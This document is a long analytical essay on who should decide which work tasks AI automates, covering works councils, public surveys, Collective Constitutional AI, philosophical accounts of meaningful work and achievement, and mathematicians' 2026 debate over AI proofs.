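Few workers could shut down an industry for five months, but German employees have some rights that don't depend on a strike. They exercise these rights through works councils, which they elect to represent them at their workplace. The Works Constitution Act requires employers to inform the council about plans to use AI in working procedures. Employers must also consult the council early enough for its objections to affect the plans, and pay particular attention to the impact on the nature of employees' work. The council may call in an expert to help it assess the AI.

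After that, the employer can generally go ahead. The council has more power over technical devices designed to monitor employees' behavior or performance. It has a right of co-determination over these, which means the employer needs its agreement to act, according to Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. The employer therefore can't act alone, but the council doesn't quite have a veto, because the committee can overrule it.

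A Hamburg labor court applied this distinction in January 2024. Rödl & Partner's *AI systems in the employment relationship* recounts that a medical technology company wanted to let its staff use ChatGPT through a web browser, and the works council asked the court to make the company block it. The court refused. According to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, the court treated the company's ChatGPT guidelines as rules about how people do their work, which fall outside co-determination.

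German workers therefore have more power over AI that monitors them than over AI that takes over their tasks. This is roughly what one would expect from the authority argument, but it is little help to a worker who mainly minds losing the task. She gets a hearing, and if her company has more than 20 employees and plans to change its operations, it must also agree a "social plan" with the council, which is meant to reduce workers' financial losses. The German union federation, the DGB, wants more, and its *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026) calls for clear new rules on co-determination over AI.

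### Income, outsiders and newcomers

A skeptic could say that the writers were only protecting their income. Most of the terms they won do concern pay and credit, and John Rogers, who co-chairs the Guild's AI committee, warned in *Written By* that studios would "take every opportunity to underpay us". Protecting one's income isn't shameful, but people worried about paying rent will defend even a task they hate, so their refusal to give it up doesn't show that the task is worth keeping.

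A hypothetical offer would separate the two motives. Suppose the dentist guarantees her receptionist the same pay and hours until she retires, even if the phone is automated. If the receptionist then gladly gives up the calls, she was worried about money, and insurance or a share of the savings would have addressed that. If she still objects, the calls matter to her for some other reason. Insurance can't settle whether that reason justifies keeping a person on the phone, so her claim must rest on the value of the activity itself.

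Hardly any workers are offered compensation when their tasks are automated. A worker who doubts that compensation will arrive or last has good reason to defend the task instead. Employers who say their staff care only about the money could test that claim by offering compensation.

Guaranteeing the receptionist's income also doesn't help the patient who wants to book at midnight, or someone who could do skilled work with AI's help but can't enter the occupation without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that unions have often excluded workers by gender, race or migration status, and a union veto over AI could protect insiders in a less obvious way.

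A veto needs to cover many employers to protect a task, but broader coverage also does more harm to outsiders. If the staff of one practice choose to keep answering the phones, patients who prefer an app can go elsewhere. If enough patients leave, the practice will have to buy the software or close, and the veto will have achieved little. If every practice in the country has the same rule, the task is safe from competition, but patients who prefer an app have nowhere else to go.

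González-Ricoy and Magaña suggest leaving final authority mainly with workers and protecting outsiders either through separate requirements of justice or by giving a limited group of those affected a say. This is sensible, but workers can't be the only ones who write those requirements, because the requirements are meant to restrain them.

People who haven't started work yet can't take part in these decisions. A receptionist two years from retirement might agree to give up the phone calls for $50 a week, and her successor would get neither the calls nor the money. Or she might insist on keeping a task that her successor will hate. The writers' contract partly deals with this problem because it expires, so whoever belongs to the Guild in 2030 can bargain again. But if studios have by then automated the work that teaches beginners to write, some of the people with the most to complain about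 will never have become members.

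## The view that the public should decide

The third view is that the public should decide development priorities. Elections give a vote to patients, parents, viewers and everyone else who lives with the results of automation without buying the system or doing the task. They also give one to people who never got into an occupation and so have no vote in its union.

If a health insurer uses AI to decide claims, for example, the insurer is the buyer and the claims examiners lose the task. A patient waiting to hear whether her policy covers an operation may care more than either of them, and she can't easily switch insurers while she is ill.

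Other effects reach people who aren't customers. If schools have AI mark essays, any effect on pupils' writing will also reach their future employers and neighbors. If studios stop paying beginners to write, viewers in twenty years may have fewer experienced writers to enjoy. If front-desk jobs disappear across a country, school leavers lose a way into work. Some of these changes might turn out well. But each buyer adds only a little to the total effect and has no reason to think about it, and workers bargain mainly over their own jobs. Voting is one of the few ways people can choose the total effect. Buyers can choose only from what laboratories and startups have built, so a public that wants a real choice needs some influence over what those organizations build.

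This argument resembles the All-Affected Principle, which would give so many people a say that it becomes unworkable. The argument's supporters can reasonably answer that nobody needs to work out who is affected by claims software if every citizen gets a vote. But that answer doesn't help people abroad. American laboratories build models used worldwide, and a patient in Nairobi can't vote in American elections.

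### What people say about work and health care

*The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a survey of US adults by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 83% expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates and 62% expect most available jobs to be dull and unfulfilling. Sixty-five percent think less meaningful work would deprive people of purpose and dignity. Yet 66% of workers are already comfortable using AI at work or would welcome it with more training.

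These answers are less contradictory than they look, because a worker can be glad of AI's help while dreading what happens when every employer uses it. Even among adults who had used a chatbot in the previous week, 80% expected a net loss of jobs. Supporters of public control are concerned with this kind of collective effect, which sales figures for AI tools would never show.

But the respondents were making forecasts, not choosing which tasks AI should do. In the same survey, 60% agreed that workers must adapt themselves rather than expect outside help, and only 11% of workers were highly confident that government agencies would be helpful if AI significantly affected their jobs. People can fear where AI is going without wanting the public to direct it, or without trusting the officials who would be in charge.

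An earlier Elon poll shows how much the wording matters. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) had people choose between two statements. The first, chosen by 64%, was that AI will undermine our sense of purpose by replacing people in "most tasks". The second, chosen by 36%, was that AI will help us find greater purpose by freeing us from "most routine tasks". Someone could easily believe both, since the second is only about routine tasks, so the result doesn't show that most people want to keep their routine tasks.

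Questions about particular tasks are more useful to a developer. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, that asked 3,488 US adults about eight health care tasks. For each task, people could accept AI working alone, accept it with a final human review, or reject it. Translating for patients was the most popular, with 26% accepting AI alone and another 52% accepting it with review. Solid majorities were also open to AI scheduling, although more people wanted a human to check the bookings than wanted to leave them entirely to AI.

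Deciding insurance claims was the least popular task. Nearly half of respondents (46%) wanted AI to have no part in it, and only 5% would let AI decide alone. It did worse than diagnosis, which is a little surprising because a mistaken diagnosis can kill. Perhaps people were thinking about whose interests the AI would serve. A hospital that buys diagnostic software usually wants the right diagnosis, as the patient does, but an insurer can save money by refusing a claim.

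Patients are a separate party from buyers and workers, and they may not even know when AI is involved. In the same survey, Pew Research Center reported, people were uncertain whether AI is used in their health care and wanted to be told if it is. Patients who don't know whether AI is being used can't express a preference about it by going elsewhere. Their views also differ by income, with 55% of upper-income adults thinking that using AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment would lead to better health, compared with 25% of lower-income adults. A national average doesn't show that gap, and poorer patients may have more reason to fear that they will get the AI instead of a doctor.

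Health care is an easy case for the view that the public should decide, because nearly everyone is a patient at some point, so a survey of the public comes close to a survey of patients. But when few people receive a service, asking the public is a poor substitute for asking the recipients. Most voters, for example, have never lived in a nursing home, and they know much less than residents do about what being washed and dressed by someone else is like.

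The public also doesn't always agree with the best-known complaint about AI, in which Maciejewska gave taxes as an example of what AI should take over. According to CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*, Americans are fairly comfortable with AI doing impersonal or boring things such as proofreading, but less comfortable with it doing their taxes, where a mistake can be expensive.

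### Performance or principle

People may be uncomfortable with AI doing a job because they think it does the job badly, or because they think it shouldn't do the job at all. A developer can fix the first problem but not the second. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate the two reasons in a 2025 working paper, *Performance or Principle*.

Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026) describe the study's design in *Morally Repugnant AI?*. Each of 2,357 US adults read the O\*NET titles and descriptions of ten occupations, randomly selected from 940. For each occupation, they said whether AI, with its current abilities, should assist workers with the core tasks, and whether it should automate those tasks. They then answered again while imagining AI that could outperform people at the core tasks for much less money.

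With current AI, a majority supported automation in 30% of occupations. With the better and cheaper AI, that rose to 58%. Support for AI that only assists workers was overwhelming throughout, at 94 to 96% according to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*

Friis and Riley measured objections of principle with seven more items, such as whether respondents would feel betrayed if they found AI in the job. They averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7. They classed an occupation as morally repugnant to hand over to AI if the whole 95% confidence interval around its average score was above the midpoint of 4. About 12% of occupations remained off-limits however good the AI was. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* lists clergy, childcare workers and therapists among them.

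In 42% of occupations, automation did not win majority support even when respondents took it as given that AI would be better and much cheaper. This doesn't quite support the institute's message to business leaders that acceptance will follow as their models improve. If the 42% includes all of the 12% of occupations that are off-limits on principle, then in about 30% of occupations better performance wasn't enough to win a majority, but the moral objection wasn't strong enough to count as repugnance. Some respondents may have been worried about unemployment. The scenario specified quality and cost but not what would happen to the workers, so respondents had to guess.

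Each occupation got only about 25 ratings, so a majority can be as narrow as 13 to 12. The overall percentages are therefore more reliable than the result for any one job. Search Engine Journal's *The Public Has Little Objection To AI Taking Search Marketers’ Jobs* reports that search marketers, who help websites rank well in search engines, scored 2.31 out of 7 for moral objection, but probably few of the people who rated the job knew a search marketer.

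Occupations are also too broad a unit for deciding what to build. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which uses of AI they would accept in their own work, and they accepted AI for some tasks but not others. One academic would use AI to get the key points for a lecture but not to write the whole lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". Similarly, someone who rejects an AI priest may be happy for AI to draw up the church's flower rota.

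Respondents also considered only one occupation at a time. Someone who approves of automating cashiers, clerks and conveyor operators separately might still hate the job market that results if developers automate them all, which could look much like the one Elon's respondents expect. Such polls therefore don't address the main reason for consulting the public, which is that separate choices can each look fine but add up to something few people want.

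### What Anthropic asked the public

The best-known attempt to let the public help shape an AI model is Collective Constitutional AI, a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. It builds on Anthropic's method of training a model to prefer responses that fit a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic's own constitution came from a small group of developers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how the researchers made another constitution from public input and trained a model on it.

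The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults who were representative by age, gender, income and geography, but excluded people who weren't familiar with generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes on statements about how a chatbot should behave. They started with 21 statements from the researchers and could add their own. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 statements.

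The researchers didn't just pick the most popular ones. Software sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers then multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other:

score = (share agreeing in group A) × (share agreeing in group B)

In practice, a statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be included. Suppose, hypothetically, that group A is twice as large as group B, and that 99% of A but only 40% of B support a statement. Overall, 79% of people support it, but its score is 0.99 × 0.40, or about 0.40, so it is excluded. Even a statement with 90% support in A and 80% in B scores 0.72 and narrowly misses the threshold.

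The researchers merged surviving statements that overlapped and reworded the resulting list as 75 instructions to the model. About half of the ideas matched those in Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the model trained on Anthropic's version in all nine categories tested, and did about as well at language and mathematics. The public can evidently influence a model's behavior without making the model less capable.

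But Anthropic had asked how the model should behave, not which tasks it should do. The instructions told participants that the chatbot would provide information, write computer code and essays, and help with scientific research, then asked for "rules/principles for behavior". A participant who thought AI should leave essays to people could have submitted that view. However, the moderators removed statements that couldn't be implemented through a constitution, such as a demand that the AI keep up with current events, and they might well have removed a statement about what Anthropic should develop for the same reason.

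Two statements came close to addressing which tasks AI should be built to automate. One, that AI should be an ordained minister, got too little support to be included. The other became a principle favoring responses that don't dismiss "the human process of creativity, credibility, and learning". A model that follows this principle may speak more respectfully about writing essays but will still write them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't address public input into organizational or governance decisions, and they worry that their work could distract from such input.

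People could vote on tasks in much the same way. "AI should decide insurance claims" is as easy to vote on as "AI should be kind". But to carry out the result, a developer would have to change its budgets and product plans rather than retrain a chatbot. Setting a budget also requires trade-offs. Participants in this project didn't have to make any, because they judged each statement separately and the researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

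### Ignorance, majorities and changing opinions

The obvious objection to public control is that most people know very little about most work. A short description of a conveyor operator's job doesn't tell a respondent which parts of the day the operator enjoys. Supporters can reply that people don't need this knowledge to judge the results. A patient who doesn't know what claims examiners do all day can still reasonably insist that a person review a refused claim. This reply supports letting the public set limits on how a service treats people, but not letting it decide which of the examiner's tasks to automate.

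Another objection is that majorities can override the few people who practice an activity. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) remarks that even Collective Constitutional AI involves a kind of majority rule. That is only partly fair, since the scoring rule is meant to stop one large group from outvoting another, but the rule protects only groups that the software detects. Suppose 30 of the 1,002 participants had been nurses, spread evenly over the two groups, and had all rejected a statement about nursing that everyone else accepted. The statement would still have passed easily, with 97% support in each group and a score of 0.94. Nurses could get some protection if a decision about nursing also needed the support of most nurses, but then the public would no longer be deciding alone.

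Critics also point out that public opinion changes as AI improves. If support for automation nearly doubles when people imagine more capable AI, a rule based on today's polls could soon be out of date. But this is a weak objection to consulting people, because a government or developer can ask them again. Someone who rejects AI because it makes mistakes ought to change her mind when it stops making them.

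Actual opinion hasn't followed the pattern of the hypothetical question, at least in health care. In Pew's 2022 survey, which IT-Online reported, 60% of adults said they would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI for things like diagnosis and treatment. AI improved a great deal over the next four years, but the figure was again 60% in 2026. The Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026) reports that in a national poll by Ohio State's medical center, the share of respondents open to AI as part of their own care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42%. Yam and colleagues found that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to worsen patients' health rose from 29% in 2022 to 45%.

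These people may not know how much AI has improved, or they may know but not trust the hospitals and insurers that use it. Friis and Riley told their respondents to assume that AI was better, but a patient has to decide whether to believe that. An experiment registered by Chan and Kurtis (2026) in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* should help here. It is designed to measure how much better AI would have to perform before people would accept it for decisions such as a judge's, and it includes a donation task with real incentives, so that respondents do more than state an opinion.

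The most promising answer to all three objections is a citizens' panel, sometimes called a citizens' jury or assembly. Organizers choose ordinary people who together resemble the public, give them time to hear evidence and debate it, and ask for a joint recommendation. Huang and colleagues suggest that letting their participants deliberate could have produced "a more reflective public voice". A panel on dental practices might hear from receptionists, dentists, nervous patients and a software company before recommending which front-desk tasks AI should take on. Its members would know more than poll respondents, and they would have to listen to the receptionists before making a decision that could go against them. The panel could also meet again in two years and consider front-desk jobs across the whole economy instead of one practice at a time.

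Panels have problems too. The organizers choose the question and the witnesses, and both choices can tilt the result. Even in Anthropic's much simpler exercise, the researchers had to decide which sample statements to offer, what counted as irrelevant and where to put the cutoff. After several weekends of evidence, panel members may think quite differently from the public they represent, and voters who haven't heard the evidence may see no reason to accept their conclusions. A laboratory that sponsors a panel can also ignore it, so Altman's wish that democratic processes should make key decisions about AI doesn't mean much until somebody has the power to hold a company to the result.

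Some people wouldn't accept the verdict of even a perfect panel. Boston University's *Generations, genders differ when it comes to AI replacing people* (2022) reports a poll of 1,000 US adults in which 79% thought it a bad idea, or not a good one, for AI to lead a religious congregation. Among people under 35, 35% liked the idea, compared with 8% of those aged 55 and over. If the younger group's view eventually wins, a churchgoer who thinks that only a person can pray with the dying won't conclude that she was wrong, because her objection never depended on most people sharing it.

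## The view that some activities deserve protection whatever people prefer

The churchgoer who wants a person to pray with the dying thinks this has value whether or not anyone wants it. People make similar claims about writing, mathematics and some ordinary jobs. If they are right about an activity, developers have a reason not to automate it, even when buyers, workers and voters would all accept its automation.

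The claim sounds less strange when applied to children. A seven-year-old who doesn't want to learn to read would be worse off if her parents gave in, even if she never found out what she was missing. Philosophers who apply this thought to adults usually hold some form of perfectionism. In *Good work*, Clark (2017) takes the human good to be the full development and expression of human capacities, which requires a lifetime of practice, and singles out the capacities to choose with passion, make things skillfully and deal with other people. On this view, someone who let AI make everything for her would miss part of a good life, however contented she was.

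In a milder version of this view, an activity is good for a person only if she wants it, but it then benefits her beyond satisfying that preference. This version can't justify keeping a task that everyone is glad to lose, but it can explain why money might not make up for losing a task someone wants to keep.

### Four goods besides money

Gheaus and Herzog, in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, defend something close to the milder version. The two philosophers list four things besides pay that people want from work, and for each they describe somebody who has it while lacking some or all of the others:

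- excellence, meaning skill or fine work, which the young Karl Marx pursued while he grappled with difficult ideas, lonely and unrecognized;
- social contribution, which a gravedigger makes even if she works alone and nobody thanks her;
- community, meaning doing things together as rough equals, which workers who make cheap ornaments can have if they get to organize the work among themselves;
- social recognition, which a comedian can win with sexist jokes that he doesn't find very funny himself.

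Automation can therefore take away one of these goods and leave the rest. A receptionist who no longer answers the phone may lose the chance to help frightened callers but keep her colleagues and her standing at the practice.

Gheaus and Herzog think the four goods matter for justice because people very widely want them as irreplaceable parts of a good life, and because money can't buy them. If a job ruins a worker's clothes, the employer can pay for new ones, but the worker can't buy excellence. Payment might still make up for the loss, a possibility Gheaus and Herzog leave open. The worker who would give up a task she enjoys for $40 a week may prefer the money even though it can't buy the task back.

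They conclude that nobody has a right to a specific job, but that the labor market should leave people a chance of these goods, either at work or outside it. Since most adults have little free time, they add, justice also requires that chances within paid work be distributed fairly. A developer could accept this and still automate the receptionist's phone calls, provided that her other tasks or her evenings gave her a decent chance of these goods.

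### Practices and achievements

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) ties the good more closely to particular activities. MacIntyre imagines offering a bright seven-year-old candy to play chess, and more candy for winning. As long as the child plays only for candy, she has every reason to cheat. In time she may come to care about analysis, strategic imagination and playing well, and then if she cheats she defeats only herself. Candy is an external good, which she could get in many other ways. The things she comes to care about are internal goods, which she can get only from chess or something like it. People need some experience of the game to recognize them. According to Humanum Review's *what constitutes good work*, the political theorist Russell Muirhead uses the same idea to explain what can be good about a job apart from its pay.

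MacIntyre uses the term "practice" for an activity with internal goods, and he doesn't count every skilled activity as one. Architecture and farming are practices, but bricklaying and planting turnips aren't. This is a problem for anyone who wants to protect individual tasks, because most tasks in O\*NET are more like planting turnips than farming. If AI plants the turnips, farming survives and the farmer may enjoy it more. But if AI also waters, weeds, harvests and plans next year's crops, a person has no farming left to do, even though no single change ended it.

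In *Achievement* (2015), Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement is a difficult activity whose result the person competently causes, which requires her to understand well enough how her actions lead to it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a novel meets neither condition, because typing the request is easy and she has little idea how the chatbot turns it into a novel. The result doesn't have to be useful, as when someone climbs a mountain, because Bradford thinks that overcoming difficulty is good in itself as an exercise of the will.

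### The achievement gap

Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion of the board game Go, retired in November 2019. The program AlphaGo had beaten him 4–1 in 2016, and he said that he would no longer be at the top even if he became number one. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, begin with his retirement and argue that automation threatens a similar loss at work. Their argument has four steps:

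1. Achievement is a key part of what makes work meaningful, by which they mean work that feels worthwhile to the worker and also is worthwhile by a wider standard.
2. An achievement is greater if its result is more valuable, if the person's own actions rather than luck caused it, if she put more time and effort into it, and if she did it voluntarily.
3. Automation tends to reduce the first three of these, even for people who keep their jobs.
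4. Most of these people don't get something equally valuable to do instead.

If all four are true, many people will still have work but little chance to achieve anything in it. Danaher and Nyholm call this an achievement gap.

The second step loosens Bradford's account. On this looser version, great effort isn't essential, since an opera by Mozart might be no less of an achievement if he found it easy to write. Effort also can't be arbitrary, because nobody earns extra praise by making a job needlessly hard. A skeptic could object, by the same reasoning, that once a machine can do a task in a second, spending a week on it by hand starts to look like needless difficulty.

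For the third step, they describe three ways of working alongside machines. Some people maintain the machines, like a touring musician's road crew, who are essential to the show but don't perform in it. Others follow a machine's instructions, like Amazon warehouse workers whose routes an algorithm plans. People who direct the machines do best, but even they may contribute less than one would think. AlphaGo's programmers, for example, didn't come up with its winning moves, some of which surprised them.

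The fourth step is the weakest, because Danaher and Nyholm support it with examples rather than data on what workers did after their tasks were automated. They consider an Uber driver who no longer has to find passengers or plan routes but drives longer hours and works harder for good ratings. They argue that extra effort on less valuable tasks doesn't make up for the loss. That may be right about the driver, but a receptionist who no longer has to answer the phone might spend more time with the patients in front of her.

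Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, distinguishes the weak thesis that automation may open some achievement gaps from the strong thesis that it may reduce people's opportunities for achievement on balance. The examples make a good case only for the weak thesis. Daniel Tigard, replying in *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, shares the general worry about automation but finds several conceptual ambiguities in the claim that it opens achievement gaps.

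Danaher and Nyholm suggest that employers could offer more autonomy or community, encourage workers to take pride in what their team achieves, or let people add a human touch to what machines make. The furniture company Sticks, for example, finishes every piece with hand-drawn artwork. But they doubt that good morale will console somebody whose whole job is stapling paper, and they think the ultimate solution may be to look for achievement outside work.

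### The mathematicians' declaration

Mathematicians argued about this publicly in 2026, when AI began solving problems that some of them had spent their careers on. Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that 25 Fields Medal winners issued a protest in September, a week after AI had solved one of the biggest problems. Terence Tao and the other medallists wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that AI companies harm mathematics by pushing to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark.

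They accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, that it could improve and speed up real mathematical study, and that the profession will have to adapt. They don't ask for a ban. But they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of understanding.

Until recently, solving a famous problem took new ideas from people, so a solution was a good proxy, an easily observed sign that somebody had understood something new. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the proof for years until students could learn it from a textbook. When AI solves the problem, people may have the answer without anybody having gained that understanding. The medallists also worry about students, whose supervisors often choose problems for them mainly to develop their skills. They fear that if AI produces such results faster than people can absorb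 them, mathematicians will stop passing ideas on to one another.

A good illustration comes from *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, in which Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. The theorem implies that two positive whole-number cubes never add up to another cube, so he looked at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 each time. He found that repeatedly taking differences also leads to a constant for other powers. This got him no closer to a proof, but it helped him understand difference sequences much better when he later learned about them at school. If a machine had given him a proof on the first day, he might never have found the pattern.

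Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, but not that understanding is everyone's goal. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he doesn't want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, sees no consensus on goals, since some of his colleagues think of mathematics as play or poetry. This is a difficulty for MacIntyre's approach, because if experienced practitioners are the ones who can recognize a practice's internal goods, it is hard to know what to protect when they disagree.

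Still, the medallists' view has support from respected mathematicians. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Peter Scholze, who signed the September declaration, had already told Universiteit Leiden (2026) in June that human understanding is the goal of mathematical research.

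Defenders of AI mathematics answer that the public has a stake too. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász imagines cancer researchers who turn down a quick cure from AI because they value the slow process of running experiments. He argues that keeping AI away from certain problems does harm if solving them would benefit the public, and he asks why society pays anyone to work on them if it wouldn't.

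The comparison is strong for mathematics with practical uses, including in cancer research. It is much weaker for pure mathematics, because hardly anyone benefits from a proof that nobody understands, while a patient benefits from a cure even if she doesn't understand it. Juhász replies that if AI writes a readable proof, people can study its techniques. That is true, but a lot then depends on whether anybody still has the time and a reason to study them.

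In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians' idea of understanding has always changed. They already rely on the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one of them can fully absorb. He also points out that determining longitude once took great skill, and nobody mourns that skill now that GPS does the work. This is a poor comparison for an activity that people value in itself, because sailors mainly wanted to know where they were. But it is a fair warning that a profession may find deep value in a skill simply because its members are good at it.

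M. Levent Doğan, whose response appears alongside Nguyen's, agrees that understanding matters more than results. But he objects that universities spent decades rewarding people for papers and citations, so it would be strange to blame machines for efficiently producing what universities had asked for. Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, goes further and argues that mathematicians are free to give pay, status and promotions to people who explain what AI has already proved. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, likewise wants mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their subject instead of asking, like spectators, what will happen to it.

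Some mathematicians want the companies to stop. After OpenAI released over 700 files of mathematics on 6 October, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) protested that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". This is the argument that workers should decide, and it gives no reason to ignore other people who wanted the results. The medallists' argument, by contrast, would still apply if most mathematicians welcomed the files.

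### Chess after the machines

Cowen's reply raises the main objection to protecting activities, which is that automating a task doesn't stop anyone from doing it. IBM's Deep Blue computer beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and an ordinary phone can now beat any grandmaster. People still play, teach and watch chess, and the best players make a living from it, although nobody protected the game from automation.

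But chess had advantages that most work lacks. Nobody bought chess moves because they were useful, so a machine that made better ones didn't take away any customers. Spectators want to see people compete, and tournament rules forbid players to consult a computer. Patients at the dental practice want the appointment and have no interest in watching a receptionist find it.

If people are no longer paid for an activity, they have less time for it. Suppose an illustrator draws for 40 hours a week until AI takes her clients. She finds another full-time job and draws for four hours at weekends, so she now needs ten years to get the practice she used to get in one. Beginners may never become good enough to find out what they are missing. Gheaus and Herzog rely on time being scarce in this way, and they accept that a basic income or much shorter working hours would weaken their case for distributing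 the goods of work through jobs. With a guaranteed income, for example, the illustrator could keep drawing all week.

Money wouldn't bring back her audience, however. Lee could have kept playing Go, and many people would have watched, but he no longer saw the point once being the best human player didn't make him the best. Other activities fade because people only came across them while doing something else. In the 1980s, Joshua Gans would go to the library for one book and notice the others around it, and many people found something better that way. Libraries later added an online "look around" feature to replace the experience. Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, admits that he hasn't used it and hasn't been to a library for decades. He could still have browsed the shelves, but he had no other reason to go. His example also suggests that people may give up a treasured experience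 without much regret.

Usefulness is the hardest of these to replace. A nurse can't go on nursing as a hobby if nobody needs her care. *Good Work: The Importance of Caring About Making a Social Contribution* argues that people mostly want self-realization at work only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. If so, a job that stops helping anyone can also lose much of its other value, even if its pay and difficulty stay the same.

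### Games as a substitute for work

Danaher had given a more hopeful answer in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), where he argues that people could flourish without work by playing games. He takes his idea of a game from Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978), which defines playing one as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but she accepts rules against carrying it there because otherwise she wouldn't be playing golf.

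This helps with the worry about needless difficulty, since players choose the difficulty for the sake of the game. Suits imagines a utopia where machines provide everything and all knowledge is on file. A scientist there can still investigate a question by choosing not to look up the answer, as people do with crosswords. Mathematicians could do the same with the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Braverman says AI has recently proved.

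Games can clearly provide excellence, community and recognition, as good chess clubs show. Danaher and Nyholm count Lee's victories as achievements even though they think the results were neither good nor bad for the world. But they think an achievement is greater when its result is more valuable, so a doctor who gave up medicine for Go would lose something even if she played brilliantly. She would contribute to other people's lives mainly by giving them someone to play against. Suits had doubts too, and at the end of his book the Grasshopper fears that most people wouldn't find life worth living if they believed they were only playing games.

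### Ranking ways of living

Even if some activities are good for people for reasons other than that they like them, many liberals would say that governments shouldn't act on this, because people disagree about how to live and the state should be neutral between them. The philosopher Richard Arneson once objected on these grounds to a right to meaningful work, which he said "arbitrarily privileges that good and those people who favor it". On this view, someone who takes a dull, well-paid job so that she can go sailing has as reasonable a plan as someone who wants meaningful work. According to Gheaus and Herzog, Arneson later rejected this objection and now thinks that justice can require meaningful work for everyone.

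A common reply is that favoring output over activity also ranks ways of living. Gheaus and Herzog argue that labor markets already favor people who care mostly about money, because the rules make that kind of life easier to pursue. But they acknowledge that this doesn't fully answer liberals, who judge a policy's neutrality by its reasons rather than its effects. A government could promote output because nearly everyone can use more money, including people who want to spend it on pottery lessons. Gheaus and Herzog therefore openly defend a mild perfectionism. They hold that the goods of work make life objectively better for people who want them, and that a government can't provide these goods just by handing out money.

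The reply works better against developers, some of whom do give output as their reason. OpenAI's charter defines its goal by economic value, and a laboratory that uses famous problems as a benchmark gives credit for the answer whether or not anyone learns from it. But companies don't usually have a duty to be neutral. A crossword publisher, for example, doesn't wrong people who prefer sudoku. Such a duty is more plausible when a few laboratories can change what most people do all day.

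A protection's effect on everyone else also matters. A ban on AI in pure mathematics would withhold results from people who want them, for the sake of a good that many of them don't share. A laboratory that stopped pursuing famous problems for prestige would withhold much less, and a university that paid people to explain AI's proofs would withhold nothing.

Somebody would have to choose which activities to protect, and people with prestige would have an advantage. The medallists' declaration had more than 7,200 signatures within five days. Receptionists who are proud of how they handle frightened callers lack that prestige, so the protected activities could easily end up being the ones professors enjoy. Gheaus and Herzog's gravedigger does work that is more obviously useful than most theorems, but it might never be included.

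## Whether developers are automating work that workers want to keep

Workers and buyers would have little to argue about if developers mostly automated tasks that workers were glad to lose. The fullest evidence on whether developers do this comes from WORKBank, a database of 844 tasks in 104 occupations that Shao and colleagues built between January and May 2025. 1,500 workers rated how much they wanted AI to take over tasks they do for a living, and 52 AI specialists rated how well the AI of the time could do those tasks.

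### What workers want to hand over

Shao and colleagues took tasks from O\*NET and used a language model to remove those that people can't do on a computer, such as washing dishes and laying bricks. They recruited workers through LinkedIn, the freelancing site Upwork, and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their sample leaned young and probably towards people comfortable with technology.

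Each worker first described her job aloud and then rated tasks she had done. For each task, she said how worried she would be about her job if AI could do the task, and how much she enjoyed doing it, leaving salary aside. She then rated how much she wanted the task automated, from 1 (not at all) through 2 (slightly), 3 (moderately) and 4 (a lot) to 5 (entirely).

Shao and colleagues describe workers as positive about a task if its average rating is above 3, which was true of 46.1% of tasks. Most of the other 53.9% averaged between 2 ("slightly") and 3 ("moderately"). A worker who picks 2 still slightly wants AI to do the task, so these averages don't show that workers want to keep all the remaining tasks. Only 6.16% of tasks averaged 2 or less, and 7.11% averaged 4 or more.

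The table shows some of the highest- and lowest-rated tasks.

| Task | Who rated it | Average rating |
|---|---|---:|
| Scheduling appointments with clients | Tax preparers | 5.00 |
| Keeping files about emergency calls | Emergency dispatchers | 4.67 |
| Recording corrections to people's pay | Payroll clerks | 4.60 |
| Reporting results in graphs and tables | Statisticians | 4.50 |
| Cataloging books and films | Librarians | 1.67 |
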